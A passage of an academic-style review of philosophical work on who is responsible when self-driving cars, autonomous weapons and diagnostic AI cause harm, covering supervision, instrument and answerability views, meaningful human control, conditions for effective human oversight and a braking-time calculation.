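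Nyholm counts two kinds of control as supervision, but they support different conclusions. The first is control over a single event, which is the power to prevent or change a particular harm when it is imminent or under way. A driver who has enough time to notice a danger and brake has this power. The second is control over continued use, which is the power to decide whether, and in what form, a machine keeps operating. Commanders have it, and so do engineers who update cars.

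Someone with control over a single event can be directly responsible for it, provided they knew, or should have known, what was happening. Control over whether a machine stays in use supports direct responsibility only for what happens later. It also gives people a duty to find out how the machine is performing, because they can't otherwise decide sensibly whether to keep using it. A commander who refuses to read the reports about the first ambulance is no less responsible for what happens on Thursday than one who has read them.

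The people who control whether the robot stays in use are responsible for the first harm only indirectly, if they should have acted differently beforehand. The commander may have ignored the robot's poor test results, or sent it to a road that ambulances used without checking that it could recognise them. Nyholm can appeal to such decisions, because he says that people are responsible partly because they initiate what their machines do. But then the commander's responsibility comes from the decision to send the robot out and from what the commander knew at the time. Being able to withdraw the robot the next day does not add to that responsibility.

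This limitation is less serious than it sounds, because there are often warnings before the first harm. A company that monitors thousands of cars may learn from near misses, or from the occasions when drivers had to take over, that the cars have trouble with buses. If it does nothing, it has neglected a power it had before anybody was hurt. An update can also change how every car in the fleet behaves, while a driver who brakes protects only the people around one car. Google exercised this power when it promised, after the bus crash, to make its software better at predicting what large vehicles will do. The promise could not undo the collision, but Google would have found it much harder to excuse repeated collisions of the same kind.

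The officers may also be satisfied with the wrong things. They will stop using the robot if it fails to achieve their goals in a way that satisfies them, but Sparrow's aircraft might well have helped to win the battle by bombing soldiers who were trying to surrender, and officers who cared only about winning would keep using it. In Nyholm's second military case, the designers adapt the robot to the officers' preferences, so they would have no complaint from such officers to act on. The officers would be very much to blame if they knew about these killings, and probably also if they had never bothered to ask. Nyholm's conclusion that someone is responsible still holds, but his description of the officers as supervisors leaves open whether they supervise the robot's treatment of civilians and prisoners or only its usefulness.

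That leaves cases where a machine that was reasonable to use caused harm without warning and too fast for anyone to intervene. Nyholm mostly writes about responsibility in general, and in that sense he is right that the people around the machine still have to answer for what happened. But the fact that somebody was supervising it does not settle whom it is fair to blame.

### Nyholm's later work

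Nyholm (2020), in *Humans and Robots*, develops the idea of collaboration into a book about how people can best coordinate and collaborate with robots responsibly. According to Sand's (2020) review, *Sven Nyholm: Humans and Robots*, Nyholm keeps the comparison with parents and children, and still locates responsibility by asking who supervises a machine, who switches it on, who monitors it and who understands it. He is more cautious about agency, doubting that there is always a clear answer to whether a robot is an agent. He treats the question as partly normative, tied to concerns about who should be responsible. Because people are so inclined to see robots as agents, he recommends looking for acceptable ways to interpret them as agents of some sort. Sand asks what we should do if the only acceptable interpretation of a robot's behaviour is that it is not an agent.

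Morales (2023), in *A Review of Humans and Robots*, emphasises another part of the view, that robots have their own kind of agency, to which different standards apply than to human agency. Morales also finds in the book a warning that people tend to misread what robots do, for instance by attributing desires to them, because human minds and laws developed in a world without robots.

In the 2017 argument, who is responsible depends on the car's kind of agency, so the reasoning may be circular if concerns about responsibility also help to decide whether a car counts as an agent. This probably does little harm, because the best parts of the argument are about who can stop or change the machine, and someone who denies that cars are agents can accept all of them.

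In 2017, Nyholm called it imperative to keep cars and weapons under control, but he allowed that someone building a robot companion might want it to be more independent. He takes this further in *A new control problem?* (2022). The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warn that people might lose control of advanced AI, and Nyholm thinks they write as if more control were always better. But in ordinary life, some kinds of control are objectionable. Nyholm therefore asks when it is unambiguously good to keep complete control over a robot or AI system, and when there is something wrong with wanting it. Supervision therefore needs a justification in each setting. In cars and weapons, other people's lives depend on it, so Nyholm's question does not obviously weaken the case for a brake pedal in a car.

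In a book on risk and responsibility edited by Placani and Broadhead, Nyholm also has a chapter on responsibility gaps, value alignment (making AI systems behave in line with human values) and meaningful human control. It distinguishes gaps about past events from gaps about future duties, and gaps in blame from gaps in praise. In *The Future of Human Responsibility*, Nyholm (2025) argues that praise and blame are asymmetrical, because people's incentives to seek praise differ from their incentives to avoid blame, and because the standards for deserving each differ.

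The largest change comes in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, in which Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. A diagnostic program reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. The program is more accurate than the radiologist, but nobody can inspect its reasoning. The radiologist has disagreed with the program before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour turns out to be malignant and the patient dies.

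Lang and colleagues consider the argument that the radiologist is responsible because he supervised the program or collaborated with it. They quote the Defense Science Board's remark that humans supervise all machines to some degree, but here it is one of the arguments that fail to close the gap. The radiologist keeps his ordinary professional responsibilities, but Lang and colleagues find it strange to say that he should bear all of the responsibility because he was collaborating, which they think is, if anything, a reason not to give him the full blame. In their view, assigning everything to the human because the program cannot be culpable is just a process of elimination.

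This is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the bank robbery case, though it does not strictly contradict the 2017 paper, which said that people bear significant responsibility but never that one supervisor bears all of it. Another important difference between the cases is that the radiologist had control over the event, since he could have recommended the biopsy, but had no way of knowing that this was one of the program's rare mistakes. He knew how well the program performed in general, which is roughly the "macro-level" understanding in Nyholm's fifth question, and that knowledge led him to defer. A supervisor can therefore be able to overrule a machine without having a good reason to do so.

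One might reply that the radiologist should have asked a colleague. Lang and colleagues answer that a second radiologist might share the first one's biases, and that asking more people will become less useful as the programs improve. They may be dismissing second opinions too quickly. They also mention that in Google's test, a program for reading mammograms did better on average than American radiologists but missed some cancers that all six radiologists in the comparison had found. Asking a colleague would have helped in cases like those, and a hospital that had read the results could be expected to arrange it.

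Lang and colleagues' own solution is for people to take on responsibility voluntarily, even though they are not to blame. Each party would take on what it is best placed to do. Hospitals and their staff should take responsibility for explaining diagnoses to patients and answering for past harm, and developers for anticipating errors and preventing them from recurring. The radiologist might apologise to the family and say that he was responsible for the patient's health, while the hospital might help with their financial losses and the developers might use the error to improve the program. Lang and colleagues think that refusing would be wrong, though not blameworthy, because all of these people chose to use or sell the program knowing that it would sometimes be wrong in ways nobody could explain.

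That reason brings their view closer to the one they reject. If people should accept responsibility because they knowingly chose to rely on a fallible machine, someone who traces responsibility back to earlier choices can say that those people were responsible all along. The remaining disagreement is about blame, and here Lang and colleagues have a good point, since relying on the more accurate program may well have been the right choice. They leave open whether their solution works outside medicine. They suggest that it might suit armies, which also have a clear organisational structure, but may be less plausible for self-driving cars. A hospital can agree in advance with its staff and suppliers who will answer for what, but a private driver and a carmaker usually have no such agreement beyond the terms the driver accepts when switching the system on.

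## The argument that choosing to use a risky machine is enough

People are responsible for much of what happens when they use a ladder, a lorry or a guard dog, and we can explain why without treating any of these as a partner. Köhler thinks the same is true of automated cars and weapons. In *Instrumental Robots*, he accepts that these machines have supervised agency and that Nyholm holds the right people responsible in his cases. But he denies that those people act together with their machines. He thinks they are responsible because they use the machines as instruments.

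### Why a passenger and a car are not acting together

Two strangers who happen to walk down the street side by side are not going for a walk together. Philosophers usually say that what they lack is a shared intention, but disagree about what that is. On two prominent theories, a car could never have one. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who act together take on obligations to each other, which a car cannot do. John Searle thinks that intentions of the form "we intend" are a basic biological phenomenon. Köhler therefore tests Nyholm's claim against a theory that is kinder to machines, Michael Bratman's. On this theory, two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if:

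1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both people's intentions, and by way of detailed plans that fit together.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

The second condition excludes some odd cases. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) mentions travellers who each plan to get the other to Boston by throwing them into the trunk of a car. In *Massively Shared Agency*, Shapiro (2011) imagines a cook who means to add water to a pan, and a second cook who secretly replaces the water with wine. Both cooks help make the dinner, but not in the way the first cook planned.

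A passenger and a car fail the first condition. The passenger intends to use the car to get home, and the car, if it intends anything, intends to drive to a certain address. Neither has to intend that "we" drive home, and the car would work just as well without such an intention. Köhler does not rule out building a machine that has one, but he thinks most machines we can expect soon don't need it.

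Nyholm has said elsewhere that he has a hierarchy in mind, and Bratman's theory does not cover hierarchies. Bratman (2008) explains in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* that it applies to a duet but not to an orchestra with a conductor. Shapiro extends the theory to hierarchies, using the example of friends who sail from New York to Nova Scotia. They failed to coordinate in storms on an earlier trip, so this time they appoint a captain. The captain intends the crew to build her orders into their plans and change any plans that conflict with them, the crew intend to do so, and everybody knows this.

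A car fits this part of the account surprisingly well, since it adopts the destination it is given and drops any route that conflicts with it. But Shapiro keeps Bratman's conditions and adds the new ones to them. The captain and crew still each intend that they sail to Nova Scotia together, and the car has no such intention.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because Köhler treats Bratman's conditions as necessary. Bratman claims only that they are sufficient, and allows that other states of mind might be sufficient too. Shapiro argues that the first condition is not necessary. In his example, a homeowner pays one man to scrape the old paint off his house and another to apply a new coat. Neither man cares whether the house gets painted, as long as he gets his money, yet they paint it together. Shapiro thinks it is enough that they accept and follow a plan that somebody designed for them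 as a group, that they settle their conflicts peacefully, and that all this is common knowledge. Accepting the plan means doing one's own part and letting the others do theirs.

A car that gives up control as soon as the driver brakes comes fairly close to that. Köhler replies in a note that Nyholm's cars need not accept any shared plan. He is probably right, since common knowledge would require the car to know that the driver accepts the plan too, but the case is less clear than he suggests.

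Köhler and Nyholm hold the same people responsible, so whether the machine is a collaborator or an instrument matters mainly for how much blame a person can pass on. Lang and colleagues thought that if the radiologist was collaborating with the diagnostic program, this was a reason not to blame him fully. If the program was his instrument, that reason disappears, just as nobody blames a surgeon less for using a scalpel. He would still have the separate excuse that he had good grounds to trust the program.

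### What people owe when they use a dog

Dogs and horses are also simple agents, and people have long used them as instruments. Köhler argues that we therefore already know roughly which duties apply.

Someone who trains police dogs for sale must train each dog well enough for its job and make sure its handler can control it. The trainer must also warn buyers of the risks and make sure they know how to handle the dog. The handler must know the risks too, use the dog only for work it is ready for, protect bystanders, and avoid treating the dog in ways that make it more dangerous. A trainer or handler who neglects one of these duties is responsible if the dog mauls somebody as a result. The makers and users of automated machines have similar duties. Köhler thinks theirs are even stricter, because people have more control over machines than over animals.

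On this view, responsibility does not depend on whether the instrument is an agent. Suppose that a dog and a machine that behaves partly at random each have a 5 percent chance of injuring a bystander. Köhler sees no moral difference between using the dog and using the machine. If he is right, Sparrow's officer cannot escape blame merely because the weapon chose its own target. The officer's blame depends on how likely the weapon was to choose a wrong target and what the officer knew about that risk.

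Like Nyholm, Köhler denies that unpredictability is an excuse. Nobody can predict all the moves of a strong chess program, but the moves hurt no one, whereas sending an equally unpredictable armed robot into battle is reckless. More often, the makers have tested a machine until it is reliable but still cannot rule out an accident. Whether anyone is responsible then depends on how likely and how bad the harm was, and whether everyone took due care.

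In his book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker also likens the person behind an autonomous weapon to the owner of a dog. The book draws on his time on a panel that, from 2017 to 2019, advised national delegations to the UN debate about banning or regulating such weapons, according to UNSW's *Should we ban killer robots?* (2022). *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, part of a training tool for people who develop AI for the UK Ministry of Defence, works out the analogy in some detail.

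If a dog unexpectedly attacks someone, the owner or handler is accountable, and the trainer or even the breeder may have to answer for it too. The authorities may have the dog killed, but to protect the public, not as punishment. Sparrow's point that punishing a robot makes no sense is therefore not a great problem, because nobody needs to punish the dog either.

The training tool also describes someone who looks after a new neighbour's dog, with only a note about its meals and its favourite toy. The sitter is accountable for what the dog does, but the neighbour shares that accountability if they forgot to mention that the dog dislikes postmen. The parallel question for a weapon is whether its operators can learn enough from a manual or need hands-on training. Handlers can also choose how much freedom to give a dog. They can let it run loose in a walled exercise area, and elsewhere keep it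 on a leash, which they can shorten if the situation changes. A commander can similarly confine a weapon to one area, or keep it under closer control when civilians are near.

Baker's version seems stricter than Köhler's. According to the training tool, someone is always accountable, even when an animal "goes rogue", but Köhler thinks this depends on the risk and on how careful people were. They may be talking about different kinds of responsibility. If a well-trained dog with no history of aggression bites a child, the owner should apologise, explain what happened and probably pay the medical bills, but may deserve very little blame. The analogy gives good support to the claim that somebody must always answer for a weapon, but much less to the claim that somebody is always to blame.

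### Where machines differ from dogs

The Strategy Bridge's *Autonomous Weapons* (2017), an essay by the naval officer Matthew Hipple, points out that armies have sent dogs into battle for about 2,600 years. Hipple thinks machines are easier to control than dogs, because engineers decide how a machine works, whereas dog training is imperfect and has to start again with each animal. Once engineers have built a machine that works, they can also mass-produce it.

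Hipple counts copying in the machines' favour, but it also spreads mistakes. A badly trained dog bites one person, but if a weapon mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, every other weapon with the same software will probably do so too, and several may fire before anyone understands the first mistake.

A handler can often see that a dog is about to attack and call it back, while a machine may act before its user has noticed anything. Handlers also spend months getting to know their dogs, whereas a car's behavior can change overnight if its maker sends it new software. Köhler is therefore right that designers have more control over machines than breeders have over dogs, but it is doubtful that users generally have more control than handlers. The makers of a machine, and the armies and companies that buy hundreds of them, should carry more of the duties than a breeder does, and the user should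 carry fewer than a handler does.

### Too many people to hold responsible

Once the duties fall on so many people, a shortage of responsible people may seem the wrong thing to worry about. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that harm by AI systems leads to an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also want to drop the idea of a responsibility gap, but in favour of "control gaps".)

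Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct, especially to the people one has harmed. He proposes that people are answerable for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. His main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people, so he owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have prevented the death. If he said that the death had nothing to do with him, he would wrong the parents a second time.

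To explain why, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The lorry driver failed to keep the child safe, and answering to the parents is part of the next best thing. Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive, but he thinks it explains our reaction to the driver better than the alternatives do.

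He then replaces the lorry with an automated car. Carol, an engineer, has designed software that speeds the car up when the road is clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which would not have happened with only the software or only the tyres. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash and not for half of it. A smaller contribution may weaken a person's duty to answer, but does not remove it. The testers, regulators, interface designers and executives had duties to guard against crashes too, so they may all be answerable as well. (By Köhler's standards Dan also looks blameworthy, since he changed the car in a way that made it more dangerous.)

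Kiener thinks this abundance creates a dilemma, because holding so many people answerable is impractical, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that people could volunteer, and so give others permission to hold them answerable. The dilemma is probably milder than he thinks. He himself says it may be appropriate to approach those with the most responsibility first, which is not arbitrary, and a company can often answer on behalf of its engineers.

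There can also be too little blame even when there is plenty of answerability. Kiener replies that if people answered to each other under a fair system, it is unclear why we would also need blame, unless the answers revealed that somebody was at fault. This may be true of the lorry driver, whose honest account might be all the parents could reasonably want. It is harder to believe about Sparrow's aircraft, because if forty people each explained truthfully how they had helped build or launch it, the relatives of the soldiers it bombed would probably still think the explanations were not enough.

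### Giving up control for a benefit

Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, proposes that when nobody seems to be responsible, responsibility should go primarily to people who meet two conditions. First, they intentionally and voluntarily exercised "prerequisite control", meaning that they made an earlier choice that led to the situation nobody could control. Second, they expected to benefit personally from that choice. Gong claims that every responsibility gap involves at least one such person, so this rule could in theory close all of them.

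Suppose a commuter lets her car drive itself so that she can answer emails, and it hits a cyclist before she could have reacted. She meets both conditions, because she gave up control on purpose and expected to gain from it. The carmaker probably meets them too, since it chose to sell a car that drives itself and expected a profit. The two conditions do not determine how to divide responsibility between the commuter and the carmaker.

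This resembles tracing, but tracing requires that the person had reason to expect trouble when making the earlier choice, and neither of Gong's conditions includes this. If the car drives better than the commuter does, she may have done nothing wrong by letting it drive, even though she meets both conditions. The rule is more plausible as a way to decide who should bear the costs. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* describes the same reasoning, that those who benefit from an action should bear some responsibility, and finds that it underlies some forms of strict liability, such as manufacturers' liability for their products.

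The second condition gives some strange results as a guide to blame. An officer who launches a weapon hoping for a promotion meets it, while one who launches the same weapon purely out of duty does not, yet they seem equally responsible for the people it kills. This also casts doubt on the claim that somebody meets both conditions in every gap. The manufacturer will usually have expected to make money, but a government arsenal might have built the weapon at cost.

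### Supervision as one precaution among several

If people are responsible because they use a machine, supervising it is one way to use it carefully. They can also choose a machine that suits the job, test it, maintain it, and limit where it can go. One precaution can sometimes replace another. For example, a guard dog needs a handler beside it in a playground, but not in a locked yard at night.

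In the argument for a responsibility gap, people are excused because they lacked control, but on the instrument view they need a good reason for giving up control they could have kept. Suppose a delivery company saves money by dismissing the staff who could stop its robots remotely, and a robot then knocks down a child whom they would have saved. The company cannot defend itself by saying that nobody was in control. Leaving a machine unsupervised therefore exposes its user to more blame if supervision would have helped. But if Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin are right that nobody can stay alert for an accident that happens once in 130 years, it may be reasonable to do without a supervisor.

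The instrument view also works better than Nyholm's when a car is out of control for only two seconds, because we can still ask whether it was reasonable to send that car down that street at that speed.

### Careful users of well-tested machines

Often, however, the choice to use the machine will have been reasonable. Suppose a woman buys a well-tested car that regulators have approved, installs every update and uses it only where the manual allows. The car then kills a pedestrian because of a fault that no test had revealed. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes a similar case, in which a wheel comes off a driver's car. The driver is blameless if she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and the fault was unforeseeable. Köhler would call the pedestrian's death an accident. If that is right, choosing to use a risky machine is not always enough to make someone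 responsible for what it does.

Köhler could instead hold the carmaker responsible. If each car has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through its own error, an owner can reasonably assume that hers will not, but a company with 500,000 of these cars on the road should expect about five deaths a year. But the company may not have neglected any duty if human drivers would have killed fifty people in the same traffic and its engineers could not have prevented more deaths at a reasonable cost.

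The standard for being well tested can change, though. *Mele's Digital Zygote* notes that risk estimates for neural networks can be tested against evidence and gradually improved, whereas our practices of blaming people developed partly because we could not reliably estimate the risks they posed. As testing gets better and cheaper, a company that skips a test will find it harder to call a resulting crash unforeseeable.

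A person can also use a system lawfully but carelessly. If the woman has twice had to grab the wheel because her car did not react to a cyclist, she has good reason to stop using the system on streets with cyclists, even though the law still allows it. The regulators did not have this information when they approved the model.

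## How much control an operator needs to be accountable

The driver of a partly automated car can take the wheel at any moment, but may not do so in time to prevent a crash. The positions described so far differ on how much this limit matters. After the Florida crash, Tesla pointed to a notice that tells drivers to keep control. Nyholm's five questions include who can take over or stop a car, but not how long that person has to do so. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would give users a duty to intervene only for as long as people can fulfil it.

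The same issue arises in automated warfare, where it is common to require only that an operator be somewhere in the "kill chain", according to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*. This requirement is too loose, because the operator may see only part of the situation, have very little time, and tend to accept whatever the machine proposes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

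A formal power to intervene brings some responsibilities. An operator whose job is to press a stop button should test it, report it if it fails, and explain afterwards what happened. But it is fair to blame her for not stopping the machine only if she could actually have stopped it. If the button did not work and she had no reason to suspect it, blaming her would be unfair.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

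Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask when a human supervisor really reduces the risks of a machine. They answer that the supervisor needs four things:

1. Causal power is the control condition again, applied to the system and its effects. An operator with a dead stop button lacks it.
2. Epistemic access is close to the knowledge condition, but the operator must actually know enough to recognise the risk and reduce it. An operator who has only a few seconds to make sense of a warning may lack it.
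3. Self-control is the ability to decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. An operator lacks it if watching a fleet of automated vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
4. Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role, above all the intention to reduce risks. A racist who supervises a university's admissions software lacks them if he overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

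Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions are enough for moral responsibility, so they sum up effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The admissions example shows why they keep intentions separate, since the racist is fully responsible for what he does but useless as a safeguard. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers adopted the four conditions.

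Causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system. The dead button is one example, and another is a workplace that ignores the operator's decisions by default. An option that is merely unattractive, such as stopping an entire production line for no reason, is still real. Cases are harder when there is a good reason to stop the line but doing so still burdens the operator. Sterz and colleagues suggest that if operators must file a report each time they override a machine, one who can't think of a good explanation may leave a bad decision alone. She bears some responsibility because she had the power to override it, and whoever made overriding harder than accepting the decision also bears some.

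In the example of the dull job, the standard for self-control is what a normal person could do, which seems right. An operator who drifts off has a good excuse if nobody could stay attentive in her job, but not if she just finds a bearable job boring. So to tell whether she has an excuse, we need to know how other people cope with the same job as well as how she behaved.

Sterz and colleagues also treat the three conditions as necessary for responsibility. If we applied them only at the moment of harm, we would excuse the drunk driver, so we have to apply them to earlier choices too. Sterz and colleagues mention that training can help people notice sooner that their attention is fading. If a trained operator notices this and could easily ask a colleague to take over, but doesn't, she is likewise indirectly responsible for what she then misses.

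The conditions also come in degrees. An operator needs "sufficient" causal power and knowledge. Sterz and colleagues leave this vague on purpose because the amount needed varies by machine, and they do not try to settle how much is enough in a given setting. For a driver who has to brake, though, we can at least calculate how much time is enough.

### A time budget for braking

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the driver brakes plus the distance it covers while braking:

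stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and its brakes can slow it by 7 metres per second every second. These illustrative numbers show how much depends on the driver's reaction time.

| Speed | Reaction time | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 1.5 s | 30 m | 29 m | 59 m |
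| 20 m/s | 5 s | 100 m | 29 m | 129 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 s | 50 m | 7 m | 57 m |

Now suppose a truck is blocking the road and comes into view 80 metres ahead. At 20 m/s, the driver has a time budget of about 2.6 seconds in which to start braking and still stop in time. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds stops with about 21 metres to spare, while one who needs 5 seconds hits the truck at full speed before touching the brake. Both drivers have a brake pedal and the authority to use it, but only the first has control over whether the car hits the truck.

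Control over a crash also comes in degrees. A driver who reacts in 3 seconds will still hit the truck, but at about 11 m/s, with 30 percent of the car's original kinetic energy. Braking can't prevent this crash, but it can make it much less serious. A driver who sees the truck in time to slow down but doesn't brake is not excused by the fact that the car would have hit it anyway.

A person supervising a car may also need longer to react than a person driving one. A driver can brake on seeing the truck, but a supervisor may first wonder whether the car has seen it and will brake by itself. The car travels another 20 metres for each second the supervisor spends wondering. Google's test driver had to make a similar judgment, at very low speed, about whether the bus would give way.

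Researchers have studied how quickly drivers resume control when a car requests it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input. The time budget is the time between the request and the system disengaging. These definitions suit Level 3 cars, which must request a takeover. In a Level 2 car there may be no request, so the budget starts when the danger becomes visible, whether or not the driver is looking.

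We can't use a single takeover time in the formula for everybody. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that takeover time depends strongly on conditions, and that much of the research comes from driving simulators. A quick takeover isn't always safe, because the driver may grab the wheel before understanding the situation. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of the situation turned their attention back faster after a takeover request. Epistemic access and causal power are hard to separate in practice, because a driver who knows what is going on needs less time to act.

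The calculation shows whether a driver could have stopped, but blame also depends on why the driver reacted slowly. If the truck had been hidden behind a bend until it was 50 metres away, even the alert driver would have hit it.

At half the speed, a driver who takes 5 seconds to react needs slightly less road than an alert driver at full speed (last row of the table). Whoever decides how fast the car may go can therefore restore a slow supervisor's control by lowering the speed. Another solution is not to rely on the supervisor for urgent decisions. In the seminar scenario that Langer and colleagues describe, a remote supervisor looks after a fleet of vehicles, and the vehicles make time-critical decisions themselves.

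### Tracking and tracing

Even an operator with plenty of time may not understand what the machine is doing or why. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) therefore proposes a standard for the whole system of people and machines, not just the operator. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many governments agreed that humans should keep control but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. The paper offers two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, adapted from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility.

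Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Suppose a commander wants to attack a building only if there are no children inside. The system tracks this reason if it would detect any children and hold its fire, and would not report children if there were none. A system that has given only right answers so far may still not track the reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly. It was detecting snow, which appeared in most of its training photos of wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon with a similar flaw could pass every test in one country and attack the wrong vehicles in another.

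"Tracing" used to mean following one person's responsibility back to that person's earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to chains of people. In their version, at least one person who helps design or use the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects.

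Neither condition requires an operator who approves each attack. A weapon could meet both if commanders understood it well and used it only where it would do what they intended. Nor does having an operator guarantee that either condition is met. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an operator whose whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Sterz and colleagues hold that someone who slams a stop button by reflex, on seeing a factory robot about to injure a worker, is acting with self-control. These views are compatible because, though both people act by reflex, the one in the factory can see what is about to happen, while the one watching the light may have no idea what it stands for.

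Under the tracing condition, operators also have duties before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots whose aircraft have a system that swerves automatically to avoid a collision. A pilot should check beforehand, or have others check, that he will be able to do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could have checked but didn't, and the system then prevents him from avoiding a crash, responsibility can be traced back to that failure. But pilots also have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, so designers have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably difficult. Private drivers can check far less. They can read the manual and notice how the car behaves, but they can't inspect its software, so more of this duty must fall on the manufacturer.

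Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe a case in which nobody meets the tracing condition and, they say, there is arguably a responsibility gap. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders know that they are responsible but overestimate the weapon because they lack training.

There is probably no responsibility gap here, if that means a gap in blame. The programmers should have told the commanders about the weapon's limits, and whoever issued it should have trained them. Failing to learn something they should have known, or to pass it on, doesn't excuse people from blame. But control is certainly missing, because nobody who feels responsible for the weapon understands it. The tracing condition is therefore a better guide to whether a system is safe to use than to whether anyone is to blame for harm it causes.

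### When reasons don't settle the matter

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, accepts much of this framework. He discusses the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and points out that arbitrarily naming the safety driver as the responsible person would not satisfy the tracing condition. The driver would also need suitable training and a car that made it feasible to act on that responsibility.

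Kozlovski objects that both conditions rely on reasons, and reasons often fail to show that one option is best. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, and it would be odd to insist that they are exactly equally good. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and thinks it is common.

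Tracking is difficult because a system has to weigh the relevant reasons against each other. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* gives the example of an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages or poor conditions. The officer might negotiate with the soldiers or punish them, and has to balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. A program could give each consideration a number and calculate the best response, but this would make the decision look more precise than it is.

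The difficulty for tracing is explaining a decision afterwards. Suppose a program recommends giving an organ to one patient when there are equally good reasons to give it to another. If the program lists only the first patient's age as a reason, the doctor who follows the recommendation can't properly explain to the second patient's family why the first patient got the organ. Kozlovski suggests, among other remedies, programs that detect such cases and refer them to a person.

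How much this matters depends on what the operator has to decide. When a car is heading for a cyclist, the reasons clearly favour braking, and a supervisor who fails to brake can't plead that the choice was difficult. Kozlovski's point is more troubling for someone who approves attacks and must judge whether a military advantage is worth a risk to civilians. Even that operator may still be open to blame. Kozlovski concedes that, for blame, it may be enough to make sure that a decision doesn't rest on clearly bad reasons. An operator does wrong by approving an option that no reasonable person would accept, but not by approving one of several acceptable options. The duty to explain the choice, however, becomes harder to meet.

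### Feeling responsible for a drone

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether operators feel less responsible when they have fewer choices, as one might expect if responsibility requires real choices. 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone, each watching ten short videos of flights. A sound signalled that the drone was in a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group.

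Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt that they knew less and had less causal influence over the outcome. But felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six actions. The single-action group made better decisions than the others, which isn't surprising because their only available action was the right one. Having two actions instead of six did not significantly improve people's decisions.

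Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making operators feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. This doesn't show that the operators are responsible. People can feel guilty about harm they could not have prevented, like the lorry driver in Kiener's example, or feel nothing about harm they could easily have prevented. The participants were also not professional operators, and no real drone could crash.

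There is a further reason for caution in the design of the experiment. To make sure that everybody experienced at least one crash, Faas and colleagues arranged the tenth flight so that every action led to one. The participants answered the questions about responsibility after that flight. None of them could have saved the drone by choosing a different action, whether they had one action or six, so by the standard of Sterz and colleagues they all lacked causal power over that crash. If the participants had the last crash in mind, those with several actions felt more responsible for something they were no better able to prevent. (They may instead have been thinking of the whole task, in which their earlier choices did matter.)

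On that reading, an operator's sense of responsibility may depend more on how many options appear on the screen than on whether any of them works. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices. A company could make its operators feel responsible by giving them a second button that does nothing useful, then cite that feeling when it blames them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

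### Whether people should supervise at all

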